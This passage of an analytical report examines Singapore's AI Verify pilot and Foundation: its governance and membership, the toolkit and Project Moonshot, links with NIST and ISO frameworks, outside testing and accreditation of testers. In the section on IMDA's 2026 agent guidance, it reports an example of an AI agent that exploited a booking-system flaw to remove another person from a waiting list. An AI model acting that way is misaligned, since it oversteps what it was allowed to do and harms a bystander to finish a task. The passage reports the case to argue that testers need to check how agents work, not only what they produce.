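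Generative AI, which produces text or images, probably affected the timing. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months into the pilot, and the toolkit had no tests for generative AI. According to the launch documents, the Foundation was to extend AI Verify to cover it. On the day of the launch, IMDA and Aicadium also published a discussion paper on the risks of generative AI, such as false answers and leaks of confidential information. IMDA said that Singapore did not intend to pass a general AI law for the time being, and that regulation could not work until technical tools and standards were ready. Building those tools was therefore a large part of its policy.

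### "The interest of over 50 companies"

IMDA said the pilot had attracted "the interest" of over 50 local and multinational companies, which could include companies that only made contact as well as those that ran a full test. *Singapore's Approach to AI Governance* (Yeong, 2022) had put the figure at more than 40 in November 2022. Its slide says the companies "have expressed in the pilot", presumably omitting the word "interest".

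Neither figure is a count of tests. IMDA probably had a more useful number, the count of registrations, because companies had to register to get the toolkit. The launch release does not give the number of registrations or completed tests, or summarise the companies' feedback. The published accounts document only a few tests.

These 50 companies are easily confused with the Foundation's general members, which numbered "more than 50" in Microsoft's copy of the release and "more than 60" in AAP's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023). A company could become a member without having used the software.

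### Who controls the Foundation

The AI Verify Foundation is "a wholly owned subsidiary" of IMDA, a government agency, according to the foundation's *About the Foundation*. Its executive director, Lee Wan Sie, was one of the officials who wrote the January 2023 article inviting companies to join the pilot.

Member companies have a contract with the AI Verify Foundation but no ownership rights. The Foundation's membership charter states that they have none of the rights that Singapore's Companies Act gives members of a company limited by guarantee, a legal form many non-profits use. The charter mentions no fee and leaves the benefits and duties of membership to each company's agreement.

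Premier members vote through a governing committee. Each appoints one representative, and the representatives choose a chair, who can break ties. Two-thirds of the representatives must be present for the committee to make a decision. With the original seven members, that meant five people, three of whom could carry a vote. IMDA had one vote, the same as Google or Salesforce, and general members had none. The committee's meetings are confidential unless it decides otherwise.

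The committee's powers are fairly modest. According to the launch release, premier members would "set strategic directions", but under the charter they provide "guidance" on strategy and membership. They have a stronger role in directing the product roadmap. The charter does not give them control of the budget or staff, so IMDA would presumably prevail in a serious disagreement.

The software licence may protect the companies better than their votes do, because a company that disliked the Foundation's direction could keep developing its own copy of the code. The Foundation releases the code under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell it, and members own what they create with it.

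### From the launch list to the membership list

The AI Verify Foundation now has nine premier members, including three that were not in the first group.

| Premier member | Known connection with AI Verify in 2022 | Premier member in June 2023 | Premier member in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Developed it with PDPC | Yes | Yes |
| Google | On the launch list | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | On the launch list | Yes | Yes |
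| IBM | Joined the international pilot | Yes | Yes |
| Red Hat | None | Yes | Yes |
| Salesforce | None | Yes | Yes |
| Aicadium | None under its own name | Yes | No |
| AWS | On the launch list | No | Yes |
| Dell | Showed interest in the international pilot | No | Yes |
| Resaro | None | No | Yes |

The launch release names only five general members, including DBS, Meta and Singapore Airlines, so it does not show whether AWS, Standard Chartered, NCS, the Land Transport Authority, UCARE.AI and X0PA joined at the start. Dell calls itself a founding member, which could be true if it began as a general member.

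Some of the seven votes were also held by connected organisations. IBM has owned Red Hat since 2019, so one corporate group had two votes. IMDA is a government body, and Aicadium was linked to the state through the state investor Temasek.

Aicadium might have inherited its place from Basis.AI, the software company it bought in 2021, but the launch release does not mention Basis.AI. Temasek had a more direct connection through its deputy chief executive, Chia Song Hwee, who sat on the advisory council that guided AI Verify and congratulated IMDA in the Ministry of Communications and Information's 2022 press release. Aicadium has since moved down to general membership, and AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say* now includes a nearly unchanged version of its 2023 statement.

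The first premier members promised little in public. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, Aicadium is the most specific, committing to develop technical audits and the capacity for third-party test labs. IBM repeats its support for AI Verify in its governance platform. Salesforce and Red Hat write about contributing but don't say what they would contribute, and Google offers its support.

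Microsoft repeated, word for word, the statement it gave a year earlier in IMDA's *Quotes from Industry and Partners*. The statement praises the toolkit but does not mention the Foundation Microsoft was joining. None of the six companies promised money, staff or code, or said it would test its own products with AI Verify, although their membership agreements may have required more.

### What happened to the software

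Opening the code attracted few outside programmers. Around the start of 2024, the project had 14 active contributors on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and they made changes infrequently. The toolkit still supported few types of model. Only IBM, Singapore Airlines and X0PA had published accounts of using it, and these were too short to show another company how to fit the toolkit into its own systems.

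The AI Verify Foundation had seven such accounts by May 2025. Two of the four new accounts are about Resaro, which tests AI for other companies, so the number of companies describing their own use of AI Verify grew from three to five.

The Foundation built a second tool for language models, Project Moonshot, instead of extending the first. Moonshot, launched in May 2024, puts sets of questions to an application and scores the answers. One true-or-false question, on whether nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken, tests the application's knowledge of Singapore. Moonshot also supports red teaming, in which testers write prompts designed to make the application misbehave. A company with a chatbot, as Singapore Airlines had in 2022, can now use Moonshot to test it. The original toolkit still tests only traditional AI, for the same three properties as in 2022.

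The testing framework has changed more. By June 2023 it covered all eleven principles. The AI Verify Foundation now lists 106 process checks, up from 85 in the 2023 sample report, and 14 of them concern security. In April 2025 the framework absorbed Veritas, which covers the testing requirements Singapore's financial regulator sets for banks and other financial firms. An update the following month extended the framework to generative AI.

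In October 2026, IMDA followed with guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. It recommends examining what an agent does throughout a task as well as its final output. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports an example from IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, in which an agent exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove another person from a waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the agent had completed its task could easily miss that.

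### Industry benchmarks

In 2022 IMDA hoped that companies would help it develop "benchmarks for acceptable levels of adherence to each principle", with different levels for different industries and uses. It planned industry workshops to agree on these benchmarks. The Future of Privacy Forum reported around the pilot's first anniversary that IMDA intended to add thresholds to the framework as the field matured.

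There is less evidence of progress on this aim than on the others. The framework's current elements are principles, outcomes, processes and evidence. They no longer include thresholds, which PDPC had included in its 2021 design.

IMDA has a Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on language models, which helps companies assess whether their results meet thresholds. It is useful for those applications, but not for the kinds of model that the pilot toolkit could test. In Moonshot, "benchmark" means a set of test questions, whereas in 2022 IMDA used the word for the score that a system ought to reach. The Foundation can therefore publish more question sets without deciding what score is good enough.

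Gathering views on thresholds was one of the pilot's stated purposes, but the launch release reports no progress on it. The missing thresholds are not entirely IMDA's fault. An acceptable error rate depends on the harm an error causes, and companies have little reason to volunteer a number that a customer or court might later hold them to.

### Links with foreign frameworks

In 2022 IMDA said it was working with the US Department of Commerce to make the two countries' frameworks compatible. The department's standards agency, NIST, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. In 2023 IMDA and NIST released a "crosswalk", a document that matches the parts of one framework to those of the other. A second crosswalk, covering NIST's guidance on generative AI, followed in May 2025, according to AI Verify Foundation's *News*.

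IMDA has also mapped AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. This reduces duplicated paperwork, because a company that has documented its risk assessment for AI Verify can see which NIST or ISO provision the same document might help it satisfy. The company would still have to meet the other framework's requirements, and an AI Verify report does not count as an ISO certificate.

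### Contributions to international standards

Singapore has proposed its own standard for testing generative AI systems, ISO/IEC 42119-8. *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a joint release by EnterpriseSG and IMDA, describes it as the first international standard for this purpose and says the proposal builds on IMDA's earlier work, including the AI Verify toolkit.

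The standard does not exist yet. In June 2026 ISO listed it as an approved project at an early stage, with a draft from a working group. It is due to be a technical specification rather than a full international standard. ISO uses technical specifications when a subject is still developing.

The connection with the 2022 pilot is weak too. The proposal, which BSI, the British standards body, published as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, covers systems that take a text prompt and produce text, which the pilot toolkit could not test. It mentions Moonshot as an existing tool but not the original toolkit. It would not settle the question of thresholds, since it leaves out quantitative details such as the minimum number of prompts in a test. Singapore has clearly contributed to international standards, but there is little sign that the pilot companies' test results contributed to them.

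### Outside testers

In February 2025 the Foundation and IMDA announced the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which brought in the independent testers that IMDA had left for later. It paired companies that had generative AI applications with specialist testing firms, and more than 30 organisations took part. The organisers published findings and case studies that May, which makes this pilot much easier to judge than the one in 2022.

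A permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed in July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). IMDA never gave a similar count for the 2022 pilot.

Two companies from the 2022 launch list have taken part in this kind of testing. Resaro worked with IMDA to test a Singapore Airlines search assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation, which finds relevant documents and passes them to a language model to write the answer. The test began with the risks of that particular application. An outside firm's examination of a language-based system was an advance on 2022, when the airline assessed its chatbot Joey itself. NCS worked with the testing firm AIQURIS on an assistant that gives career guidance.

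The most recent group in the sandbox also included two recruitment products, from impress.ai and Jobstreet. Both had outside testers, unlike X0PA's shortlisting model in 2022.

The sandbox is still a gentle form of scrutiny. Companies volunteer for it and can keep regulators from observing. Some testers have worked for free, and the Foundation accepts that they may hope to win paid work later, which gives them some reason not to upset the company whose system they are testing. But they can find problems that the company's own staff missed or preferred not to look for.

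### Certification

In its 2022 plan, IMDA also called for certification bodies that would approve outside testers' reports and "certify performance claims about AI models". The Foundation is accrediting the testers instead. Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026, and on 14 October the Foundation named the first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

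The AI Verify Foundation charges no fee for accreditation and checks a testing firm's technical skill, finances, track record and capacity. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only the kinds of test the firm has shown it can do. It can assure a buyer that a tester is competent to look for, say, leaks of personal data, but not that any particular chatbot is free of them. Even a good test may be out of date once the developer changes the system.

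Resaro's position is a little awkward because, as a premier member, it has one of nine votes on the committee that guides the Foundation, which has now accredited it and may introduce it to customers. The charter gives the committee no role in accreditation decisions, and Resaro had more relevant experience than most applicants could have had. Still, the accreditation would be more convincing if the Foundation explained who assessed Resaro and how it kept the firm's representative out of the decision.

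Companies that want a certificate can seek one under ISO/IEC 42001, for which EnterpriseSG, a government agency, runs a national accreditation programme. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate could show that a bank has a sound process for reviewing its credit model, but not that the model treats borrowers fairly.
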